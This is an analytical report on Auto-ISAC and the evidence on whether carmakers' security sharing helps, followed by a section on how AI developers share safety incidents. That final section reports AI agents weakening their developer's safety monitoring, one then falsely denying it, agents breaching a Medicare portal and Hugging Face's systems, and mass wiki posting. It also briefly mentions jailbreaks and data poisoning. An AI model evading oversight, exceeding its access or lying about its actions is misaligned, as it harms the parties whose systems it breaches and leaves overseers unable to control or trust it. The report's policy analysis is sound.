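GAO interviewed 32 people and companies for its March 2016 study, which it carried out while the carmakers were setting up Auto-ISAC. They comprised eight carmakers, eight suppliers, three vehicle security firms and 13 experts, seven of them leading researchers. The problems they named most often were:

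| Problem | How many of the 32 named it |
|---|---|
| Poor transparency, communication and collaboration in the supply chain | 15 |
| The cost of building in security | 13 |
| The industry's lack of security expertise | 13 |
| Long development cycles | 12 |

The top answer was mostly about carmakers and their suppliers rather than rival carmakers, so it isn't clear support for an ISAC. Several suppliers complained that carmakers gave them security requirements without explaining what the rest of the system did, so they couldn't spot problems or suggest better protection. Carmakers complained that suppliers treated their code as a trade secret, and one expert said a carmaker could really know only how that code performed in tests.

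Auto-ISAC could do little about this at the start, when its membership was limited to carmakers. Admitting suppliers helped, and it is now trying to address the problem more directly through its TRACK programme, which gives carmakers a shared framework for assessing suppliers' security and continuous monitoring of their internet-facing systems. According to Auto-ISAC, the programme was moving from a pilot into its first regular operations in June 2026. If several carmakers accept the same assessment, a supplier can presumably answer one set of questions instead of many.

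The 13 respondents who named cost meant the cost of making cars secure, not the cost of sharing information. Profit margins on cars are narrow, and one supplier said that the price of a chip could range from 50 cents to 5 dollars depending on its protections. Redesigning a car's internal network would cost far more. These costs affect sharing indirectly, because a warning is worth less to a carmaker that can't afford to act on it, and knowing about an expensive flaw may be worse for the company than not knowing.

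Interviewees generally expected good results from an ISAC, but some were sceptical. One sceptic gave two reasons that would also follow from the economic models: companies would be sharing sensitive information with competitors, and their vehicles differed so much in electronics and parts that one company's flaw might have little relevance to another.

The interviews are useful evidence of what worried the industry in 2015 and early 2016, but GAO did not choose the interviewees at random. Those it asked about Auto-ISAC had hardly any experience of it, so they were making predictions. GAO doesn't appear to have repeated the interviews.

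### Tesla's absence

Auto-ISAC listed 76 members and five pending applicants on 1 September 2023, and Tesla was in neither group. The law firm Snell & Wilmer wrote in an undated article that the members included every carmaker operating in North America except Tesla, but the 2023 list also lacked Jaguar Land Rover.

Tesla does not appear to have joined since. Auto-ISAC usually announces new members, and it seems never to have announced Tesla. The member logos on Auto-ISAC's website in April 2026 included Jaguar Land Rover but not Tesla, though this is weak evidence because Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Rivian were also missing, and all three had been on the 2023 roster. Auto-ISAC claims to cover 99% of light-duty vehicles on North American roads, but that could be true without Tesla, whose cars probably still make up only about 1% of them.

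Tesla doesn't seem to have publicly explained its absence, but it may have economic reasons. It designs more of its own electronics and software than most carmakers do, so a flaw in a rival's car is less likely to affect a Tesla. If the calculation used a 10% chance of a shared flaw instead of 60%, an average warning would be worth $1 million to the recipient instead of $6 million. Tesla's own discoveries would be less useful to its rivals for the same reason. Tesla can also repair most software flaws remotely within days, so it may gain less from early notice than a carmaker whose customers have to visit a dealer.

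Tesla has other ways to learn about its flaws. It pays outside researchers who report them, and its cars are regular targets at Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into vehicles and chargers. The January 2026 contest offered more than $3 million in prizes and included a category for Tesla vehicles, according to Auto-ISAC. The organisers report the flaws to the affected companies for repair before publishing them. Other carmakers benefit more from this than from silence, because they can eventually read about the flaws, but they learn of them later than they would from an alert between members.

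Tesla can still benefit from some of Auto-ISAC's work without being a member. It can read the published guides and the Automotive Threat Matrix for free, and a supplier that learns of a flaw through Auto-ISAC can warn all its customers, including non-members. This gives Tesla less reason to join.

Tesla's absence suggests that the threat of exclusion would do little to sway a large carmaker that shares few parts with its rivals. It would matter more to a company that buys most of its electronics from the same suppliers as everyone else. Tesla may also be worse off in ways nobody can see, because a non-member can't know which warnings it missed. It still uses chips, cellular modems and open-source code that other carmakers use, and a flaw in one of those could affect its cars as easily as theirs.

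## Whether the sharing has made vehicles more secure

Nobody appears to have published good evidence on whether Auto-ISAC has made vehicles harder to attack. The figures it releases mostly describe its activity. Several well-documented hacks and flaws since 2022 suggest that information was often available but companies didn't act on it in time.

### What would count as evidence

An alert makes cars safer only if a member reports what it has found, other members discover that they have the same problem and fix it sooner than they otherwise would have, and an attack fails as a result. Auto-ISAC's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 contain little about what happens after companies take part.

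| Stage | Figure that would measure it | In the 2022 or 2023 report? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies take part | Members, market share, attendance | Yes |
| Members report what they find | Submissions per year | No |
| Recipients repair flaws sooner | Days from alert to repair | No |
| Attacks fail | Attacks averted | No |

Auto-ISAC's *2022 Annual Report* lists 546 registrations for that year's summit and says 83% found the content valuable. Its *2023 Annual Report* says an average of 250 people joined each monthly community call. Other ISACs publish similar figures. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, reports that it distributed 350 reports and newsletters and tracked more than 8,400 ransomware incidents. These figures don't show whether the centres prevented any attacks.

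Auto-ISAC has more revealing figures in its internal metrics on sharing. In 2022 its board endorsed a "Commitment to Share", in which members pledge to share security information and threat intelligence. The next year a committee reviewed the metrics and recommended ways of "improving participation and tracking of Member activity", so it evidently thought that members could do more.

Members and officials praise Auto-ISAC. Monica Mitchell of Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, wrote in the 2022 report that membership had helped her company gather intelligence and train its staff. Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, told the 2025 summit that Auto-ISAC does "outstanding work". Both know far more about the organisation than outsiders do, but Mitchell sat on its board and NHTSA is a long-standing partner. Neither statement gives an example of a flaw that a company fixed faster because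 of an alert.

Averted attacks would be hard to count, because a company that fixes a flaw rarely learns whether an attacker would have used it. Repair time is a more practical measure. Auto-ISAC could ask members how long they took to fix each flaw after an alert and publish the median without naming anyone.

Auto-ISAC says on its website that its goal is "zero safety-related cyber incidents in the auto sector". The goal is sensible, but meeting it would be weak evidence that Auto-ISAC works, because such incidents were extremely rare to begin with. If criminals caused one every ten years on average and Auto-ISAC had no effect, the chance of a decade with none would still be about 37% (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37).

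### Why there is no comparison group

Auto-ISAC's effect on security is hard to measure by comparing its members with similar carmakers that never joined, because members account for about 99% of light-duty vehicles on North American roads. Tesla appears to be one of the few exceptions, but it writes more of its own software, which could also explain any difference in flaws. A comparison would also miss any benefit that also reaches non-members, such as any from the public guides.

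Comparing the industry before and after 2016 doesn't work well either. Carmakers have since connected many more vehicles to the internet, researchers have looked harder for flaws, and UN Regulation 155 has made security management compulsory in some markets. Any of these could have changed the number of known flaws.

The effect of joining would be easier to measure among suppliers, because they joined over many years. Twelve companies, most of them suppliers or smaller vehicle firms, joined in 2022 alone. A researcher could measure how quickly each supplier repaired flaws before and after it joined, then compare the change with that at suppliers that had not yet joined. However, a company might join just after hiring a security team, and the team could then explain much of the increase in repair speed. The study would also need repair records that companies normally keep private.

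### Flaws are moving from the car to the cloud

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden compared 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024 with those from the previous decade. They identified whether each came from the design, the programming or the software on the car's chips. gHale (2026) reported in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled, and that these had become the most common places to find a flaw.

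Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, said some of the weaknesses were surprisingly basic, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation. The team also found weaknesses similar to the one in the 2015 Jeep, where the entertainment system gave access to the steering and brakes, even though that was one of the industry's best-known security lessons. That such weaknesses persist suggests that knowing about a problem isn't enough to fix it, although there might have been more of them without Auto-ISAC.

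The size of the shift is uncertain. VicOne, which sells vehicle security products, found that more than 77% of automotive vulnerabilities in 2024 were in onboard systems. The two groups presumably chose or classified flaws differently. All such counts also depend on where researchers look and what companies disclose, and the Swedish team found that chipmakers vary in how openly they report flaws. A successful ISAC might raise the count by encouraging members to look harder for flaws.

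In December 2024, the public learned that a cloud flaw had left data from about 800,000 of the Volkswagen group's electric cars openly accessible on the internet for months. The data included owners' contact details and precise records of where the cars had been. A whistleblower tipped off a group of ethical hackers, and the company closed the leak. No criminals are known to have used it before then. Volkswagen was an Auto-ISAC member and had held a board seat in 2023, but membership could hardly have prevented this mistake, because rivals had no reason to inspect its cloud storage.

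This changes what information is useful in an alert. If four carmakers buy the same faulty telematics unit, one warning covers all their cars. But if one carmaker sets up its own cloud service badly, the others don't have that exact flaw, though they may have made a similar mistake. To find out, they need a description of the mistake and a way to test for it, and somebody to run the test.

### Attacks are still increasing

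Upstream, a vehicle security company, analysed 494 publicly reported incidents in the car and mobility industry for its 2026 report. It counted 409 in 2024 and 295 in 2023, according to CBT News' *Security report reveals alarming trends in auto cybersecurity threats*. So reported incidents rose by 39% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. WardsAuto reported that attacks "more than doubled" in 2025, which doesn't fit these totals. WardsAuto may have confused all attacks with ransom attacks, which did double.

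Ransom attacks made up 44% of the 2025 incidents, or about 217. If that was twice the 2024 number, the number of other incidents fell slightly, from about 300 to 277. Based on Upstream's figures, all of the recent growth therefore seems to have come from criminals extorting money from companies.

Attacks might have risen faster without sharing, so these figures don't show that it has failed. They also cover only incidents that became public. Upstream sells protection against the threat it measures, and its investors include BMW, Hyundai and a fund run by Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi. It is also one of Auto-ISAC's strategic partners.

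### Flaws in many brands' websites

In late 2022 a group of researchers led by Sam Curry tested the websites and apps that carmakers and owners use to control cars remotely, and found serious flaws at more than a dozen brands. They told the companies, then published the results in January 2023 as *Web Hackers vs. the Auto Industry*.

The researchers could locate, unlock and start Kia, Honda, Acura, Nissan and Infiniti cars using only the car's identification number, which anyone can usually read through the windscreen. For Hyundai and Genesis they needed only the owner's email address. At BMW and Mercedes-Benz they got into internal systems. They also gained administrator access at Spireon, a vehicle-tracking company whose system managed about 15 million devices. Criminals are not known to have used any of these flaws, so there is no meaningful estimate of their cost.

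One of the flaws affected several brands because they used the same supplier. SiriusXM, better known for satellite radio, ran connected services for Honda, Nissan and their luxury brands, Acura and Infiniti. Its system accepted a car's identification number alone as proof that a request came from the owner. SiriusXM said it fixed the problem within a day of receiving the report.

SiriusXM supplied several carmakers, but the flaw was on its own servers, so one repair protected every customer at once. An Auto-ISAC alert could have helped if a member had noticed the problem earlier, but once SiriusXM knew about it, the carmakers had little left to fix. Also, neither SiriusXM nor Spireon was on Auto-ISAC's roster at the end of 2022.

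Sharing was more useful to carmakers that built their own websites, because they could check for similar mistakes. Auto-ISAC gave the subject some attention in 2023. Its members' security chiefs discussed problems with supplier portals, and in May Upstream gave members a talk on the security of APIs, the interfaces through which apps and servers exchange requests. Auto-ISAC's public call in December was about the risks that APIs create for connected cars. Kia and Subaru were members at the end of that year.

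In June 2024 Curry and several colleagues found another way to take control of Kias, this time starting from a licence plate. Kia's website for dealers let an outsider register as a dealer. The attacker could then look up a car's owner and quietly add themselves as a second user who could unlock and start the car. The attack took about 30 seconds and worked on most Kias made after 2013. Kia took about two months to fix the flaw.

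That November, Curry and Shubham Shah broke into a Subaru employee website. They reset an employee's password using little more than the person's email address, then got around a second security check. This let them unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see where a car had been over the past year. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day.

These two cases are some of the best available evidence against the claim that sharing has made vehicles much more secure. Kia had been among the brands in the first set of findings. Both companies belonged to a forum that had discussed this general type of risk, and the original research was free to read. Yet Curry's colleagues found serious flaws at both companies within two years.

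However, the evidence is lopsided, because outsiders would probably never have heard about it if another member had checked its website after one of the 2023 talks and closed a similar hole. It is also unclear whether the people who built the Kia and Subaru websites ever received Auto-ISAC's warnings. A carmaker may send its vehicle security engineers to Auto-ISAC while a separate department or outside contractor runs its dealer website.

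### The attack on CDK Global

CDK Global sells software that car dealers use to manage sales, stock, customer records and repairs. On 19 June 2024 it shut down most of its systems after a ransomware attack, and a second attack interrupted its first attempt to restore them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 15,000 US dealerships used CDK's software. Many went back to pen and paper, and CDK took about two weeks to reconnect nearly all the dealerships. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated that dealers lost about $1 billion. CDK reportedly paid the attackers a ransom of about $25 million.

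CDK was not on Auto-ISAC's roster at the end of 2023. It might not have qualified, because Auto-ISAC requires suppliers' products to give vehicles some function, and dealer software arguably doesn't. Independent dealers don't clearly fit the membership rules either, so the businesses that suffered most were probably outside Auto-ISAC too.

Auto-ISAC's threat assessment for 2024 correctly predicted that ransomware groups would attack some carmakers, suppliers and service providers. But the prediction was so broad that it was almost certain to come true, and it would not have helped CDK identify which weakness to fix.

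CDK does not appear to have explained publicly how the criminals got in, so it is unclear whether a more specific warning could have prevented the attack. Sharing might have been more useful during the outage. Carmakers whose systems exchanged data with CDK's needed to know whether the attack could spread to them and when they could safely reconnect. Auto-ISAC may have helped its members with this, but there is no public sign that it did.

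### The shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover

The most expensive of these cases was the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). MSCI's *JLR Attack Reveals Auto Industry Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) dates the attack to 31 August 2025. The British carmaker shut down its own systems to contain the damage, which stopped production at its factories. On 10 September it acknowledged that the attack had affected some data, according to ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover u-turns on cyber attack containment claims*.

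On 23 September 2025, JLR extended its shutdown to 1 October (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). On 29 September, it said that some manufacturing would resume "in the coming days". The assembly lines were still idle on 30 September (Bryant, *Jaguar Cyber Attack Is Code Red for Manufacturers*, 2025), and a phased restart followed in October.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that assesses major cyberattacks, estimated the damage to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, CyberMaterial reported. OffSeq's *Jaguar Land Rover confirms major disruption and £196M cost from September cyberattack* puts JLR's own cost at £196 million, which appears to cover the response to the attack but not the lost sales. In the quarter to 30 September, JLR's sales to dealers fell 24% from a year earlier, to 66,165 vehicles, and retail sales fell 17%.

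Much of the harm fell on other companies. JLR's British supply chain involves more than 120,000 workers, and the UK government offered a £1.5 billion loan guarantee to help restore it. JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance. The case is an extreme example of why a carmaker may invest too little in security if it considers only its own losses.

It is unclear whether JLR belonged to Auto-ISAC when the attack happened. JLR was missing from the rosters of September and December 2023, but its logo was on Auto-ISAC's website by April 2026, so it probably joined in between. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Jaguar Land Rover* page lists JLR as a member of that trade association, but that membership would not have given it access to Auto-ISAC's alerts.

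In any case, JLR may have had a warning. A member of the group that claimed responsibility told *The Telegraph* that the attackers had used a well-known flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, according to motors.mega.mu's *JLR confirms data affected in cyber attack* (2025). SAP released an emergency fix for a serious NetWeaver flaw in April. The security company Onapsis found that in August, after a wave of attacks earlier in the year, hackers leaked code for exploiting an SAP vulnerability. If the attackers used the flaw SAP fixed in April, JLR could have learned about it and how to fix it without help from rivals.

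JLR has not confirmed how the hackers got in, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate or mislead. But there had been other warning signs. In March, researchers at Hudson Rock reported an earlier hack of JLR that used malware designed to steal login details. In April, hackers linked to the same group attacked the retailer Marks & Spencer and disrupted its business for weeks.

An alert from another carmaker might still have helped. Large companies receive more security advisories than they can act on immediately, so they have to decide which fixes justify interrupting the business. A report that attackers had just used the SAP flaw against a rival could have made fixing it JLR's top priority. There is no public sign that any carmaker sent or received such a report.

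Information from the attack could also have helped other companies. Bridgestone Americas, a tyre maker that was not on the 2023 roster, halted production at several factories after a separate attack in early September. Around the same time, hackers obtained customer contact details from Stellantis, an Auto-ISAC member, through an outside customer service centre. Security researchers linked that breach to ShinyHunters, one of the groups associated with the JLR attack, so details of how the criminals worked at one carmaker might have helped another to recognise them.

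By 10 October, nearly six weeks after the attack, Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2025) was using public accounts of the case to draw lessons for hospitals. Auto-ISAC may have given its own members better information much sooner, but because of its confidentiality rules, the public would not necessarily know.

### What happened in other sharing schemes

Information sharing elsewhere is better documented. The US government runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and agencies exchange indicators, the technical traces of cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in September 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

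This was partly because a major federal contributor had stopped sending indicators over security concerns. The audit also criticised the federal cybersecurity agency for having no adequate plan to recruit and keep participants. The decline happened even though the 2015 Act provided full legal protection throughout the period. It shows that a sharing scheme can depend heavily on one contributor, and that the number of members is a poor measure of how much information they share.

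Auto-ISAC launched its own automated exchange in 2022 but did not report how much information was shared through it in that year's annual report or the next. Volume would be an imperfect measure, because attackers can change internet addresses within hours, and a long list of old addresses may be less useful than a short list of current ones.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), by Vector Guo Li and colleagues, compared dozens of threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of suspicious internet addresses and harmful files. It found that most feeds had little in common and that each covered only a small part of the threat. Stefan Savage, who had helped lead the research on the GM sedan, was a co-author.

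Expensive feeds had the same problem. Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial providers in *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020). Even for 22 attacker groups that both providers claimed to track, only about 2.5% to 4% of their indicators overlapped on average. When both listed the same indicator, one typically listed it about a month after the other.

Little overlap can be an argument for sharing, because each participant sees something the others miss. But it also means that even a combined list may miss most of what attackers are doing, so a carmaker that finds nothing in its feeds shouldn't conclude that it is safe.

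Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. The interviewees worried less about coverage than the researchers had expected. They were short of analysts' time, so they valued information that somebody had already selected and explained. This finding is encouraging for Auto-ISAC, whose staff filter reports and add advice before sending them out. It also suggests that sending members more reports could make things worse if nobody has time to read them.

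A later study, *Helping Hands* (2022), came closer to measuring what a community adds. Bouwman and another team studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which more than 4,000 volunteers joined to share information about criminals exploiting the pandemic. They found that the coalition's list of harmful web domains mostly repeated what existing sources contained, and that less than 4% of the entries related to COVID-19.

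The most valuable part of the list was the small portion related to COVID, the subject that had brought the volunteers together. Existing detection systems had already identified about 58% of all the domains on the list when the coalition added them, but only 25% of the COVID-related ones.

For Auto-ISAC, the equivalent is probably what members discover about their own vehicles and suppliers. Its daily digest of public news may save companies time, but a carmaker could assemble much of it without being a member. The number of original vulnerability reports from members, and the proportion that were new to other members, would be better measures of Auto-ISAC's value than the number of members or the size of its summit.

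## What AI developers share about safety incidents today

Since March 2025, six American companies that develop advanced AI have had a private agreement to warn one another about dangers. Developers must also report some incidents to governments, and a few publish accounts of their own models' misbehaviour. As of early December 2026, rivals probably learn most about such misbehaviour from these accounts, often months after the event.

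### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It is a non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Amazon and Meta have since joined. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

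- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is responsible and what technical traces they leave.
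- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Carmakers exchange the first two kinds as well, but cars have nothing much like the third.

It is less clear whether the agreement covers a model that misbehaves without any attacker. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, got out of its test environment, members could probably report this as a flaw or as a worrying kind of autonomy. But the Forum's published examples of flaws are all things that people do to models, so members may not think to report unprovoked misbehaviour.

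The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what members could share. Its main published antitrust safeguard limits how recipients use the information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. A company that receives a rival's jailbreak can use it to repair its own model, but presumably not to win over the rival's customers. The Forum does not appear to have published its information-sharing agreement, so outsiders can't tell who screens out competitively sensitive information or whether a company can send a report anonymously.

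The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also developed guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe the improvements or say how many reports members had sent, so its evidence is as hard to assess as Auto-ISAC's.

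The most specific account concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to copy some of its abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Both accounts could be true if the companies share signs of distillation without planning a joint response.

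Members may hear about a flaw before the public does, but the Forum has not published a deadline for warning them or figures on how long warnings take. Companies outside the Forum receive no information directly. Just Security noted in August that these include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all start-ups and smaller companies. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

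Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its model is FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. A standards body would not necessarily pass incident reports from one developer to another.

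### The AI-ISAC that has not opened

The Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. Homeland Security officials were to set it up with the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence", as Cybersecurity Dive quoted the plan.

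Six months later, on 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the centre. He said he knew of no timeline for completing it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since, so developers cannot yet learn from it.

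Some people doubt that AI needs a new centre. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, called for using existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum argued in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Both organisations already run sharing schemes that a new centre might compete with. But their argument has some support, because the Forum's members were already exchanging jailbreaks while officials were still discussing the AI-ISAC.

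Even if the AI-ISAC opens, it may not help much with misbehaving models. The plan's wording is about security threats, and an agent that deceives its own developer may not count as one.

### Reports that the law requires

California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and New York will require this from 1 January 2027.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | What rivals learn |
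|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, within 24 hours to a suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same kinds of incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | Probably only what the office puts in its yearly reports |
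| The EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". The code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Nothing directly |

California's deadlines look strict, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
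- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

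The first three kinds of incident in California's definition require actual harm, so most near misses don't qualify. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer apparently doesn't have to tell the state. Only the fourth kind covers a warning sign, and the developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Carmakers have similar discretion when they decide whether a software flaw is a safety defect.

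The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Under the code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, developers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. These deadlines apply to a first report, which can be brief, and the developer sends further details later.

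Under the code, a model copying its own weights somewhere it shouldn't is a cybersecurity breach. A break-in by an AI agent could plausibly count too, so the EU rules are more likely than California's to cover the incidents developers have recently disclosed. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and some of the most worrying behaviour occurs during testing.

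None of these laws works as a warning system for rivals. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and other developers are unlikely to learn what to fix from a yearly summary without names. A developer could report an incident to the state within 15 days, but its rivals might wait a year to read about it in general terms.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were pending on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

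The Frontier Model Forum wants lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argued that companies would limit what they share if joining a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report. It also considers voluntary channels better for near misses and early warning signs. The concern about reporting duties resembles carmakers' worry about recalls, but it is probably minor for AI developers in the United States at present because so few incidents are reportable. The argument about near misses depends on companies sharing them, and the Forum has published no evidence on how often they do.

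### What companies tell the public

OpenAI has published the largest known set of such cases, though it published some of them after outsiders had exposed one. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts linked to OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

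OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) that it had already shared. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it added that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish a framework within weeks.

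Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. California's definition supports his claim about the laws, since the wiki posts do not appear to have killed or injured anyone, and writing on a neglected website is far less serious than a catastrophic risk.

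By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to an October report in Fortune. Rivals relying on publication may therefore have waited months to learn about some of them. Victims can also wait months. The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to the magazine Information Age.

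On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported. This comes close to California's fourth category, but OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent in their tasks. If so, the incidents might not meet the law's requirement that they show an increase in catastrophic risk. Rivals could still use the published account to check whether their own agents treat similar instructions the same way.

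Anthropic publishes many of its examples of safety incidents in system cards, the safety documents that come with its new models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by an outside evaluator, includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in the evaluator's assessment in February and March 2026 shared only two more, anonymously. Anonymous sharing lets rivals learn about incidents that a company won't publish under its own name. The evaluator also found that many public accounts were hard to interpret because they contained too little information. System cards can also be late warnings, because they normally come out with the model, which may be long after the incident.

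On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about a discovery rather than an accident. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The ability to find such weaknesses would probably count as a capability of concern under the Forum's agreement, because it could also help an attacker.

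The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government referred to the findings in an announcement on 2 December, and the companies published their own statement three days later. They had made the discoveries "in recent months", so other developers probably waited weeks or months for public confirmation.

Rivals can learn from the statement that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to those methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. But they will not publish how they found the weaknesses, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Other developers can protect their own systems without that information, though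 they would find it harder to test whether their models can make the same discovery, which they may need to know before releasing them.

### Whether the 2015 Act covers AI incidents

The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, so whether it protects AI developers depends on what happened.

The Act applies most clearly to outside attacks on a model. If criminals break into a developer's servers to steal a model's weights, their method is a cyber threat indicator. The Act applies less clearly to jailbreaks, because it covers methods of defeating a security control, and a model's trained refusal to help build a weapon may or may not count as one.

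Copying a model through its outputs is harder to classify, because the copier may do nothing more than ask it many questions. Under the Act, an action that only violates a consumer's terms of service is not a cybersecurity threat. A company that creates false identities to avoid a ban does more than violate terms of service, and a business customer's contract is arguably not a consumer agreement. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether developers may rely on the Act when they compare suspicious accounts.

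The Act is least suited to incidents in which a model itself misbehaves. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, as an OpenAI model did to the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, the Act probably covers a description of the weakness the agent exploited. But rivals would also want to know why the model did it, and the answer may lie in how the developer trained it. Training details look much more like trade secrets than cyber threat indicators.

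Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share. He still thought Congress should update them to deal with things like distillation, and suggested renewing the Act unchanged for a few years to give Congress time to do so. An article in Just Security argues that the Act focuses on traditional cybersecurity and does not cover current AI risks. Its authors' institute advised the sponsors of a bill that would fill this gap, so they have a reason to emphasise it. The Act probably does cover much of what companies need to share about attacks, as Daniel suggests, but it probably covers little about misbehaviour by AI models.

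Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July 2026. The table compares it with the 2015 Act. The table's answers are interpretations, because the bill is not law and no court appears to have applied the 2015 Act to such cases.

| What developers want to discuss | Does the 2015 Act protect it? | Would the 2026 bill? |
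|---|---|---|
| Thieves working for a hostile state stole a model's weights | Yes, for the method they used | Yes |
| A company under the Chinese government's control copied a model by questioning it | Arguable | Yes |
| An American rival copied a model in the same way | Arguable | Only if this creates one of the bill's other listed dangers |
| An agent switched off its developer's monitoring | Arguable | Yes, if this substantially reduced the developer's control |
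| A model lied about finishing a harmless task | Probably not | Probably not |

The last row matters because developers may see many small deceptions before a serious one. Neither law would clearly protect them if they shared information at that stage, although ordinary antitrust law might well allow the sharing.

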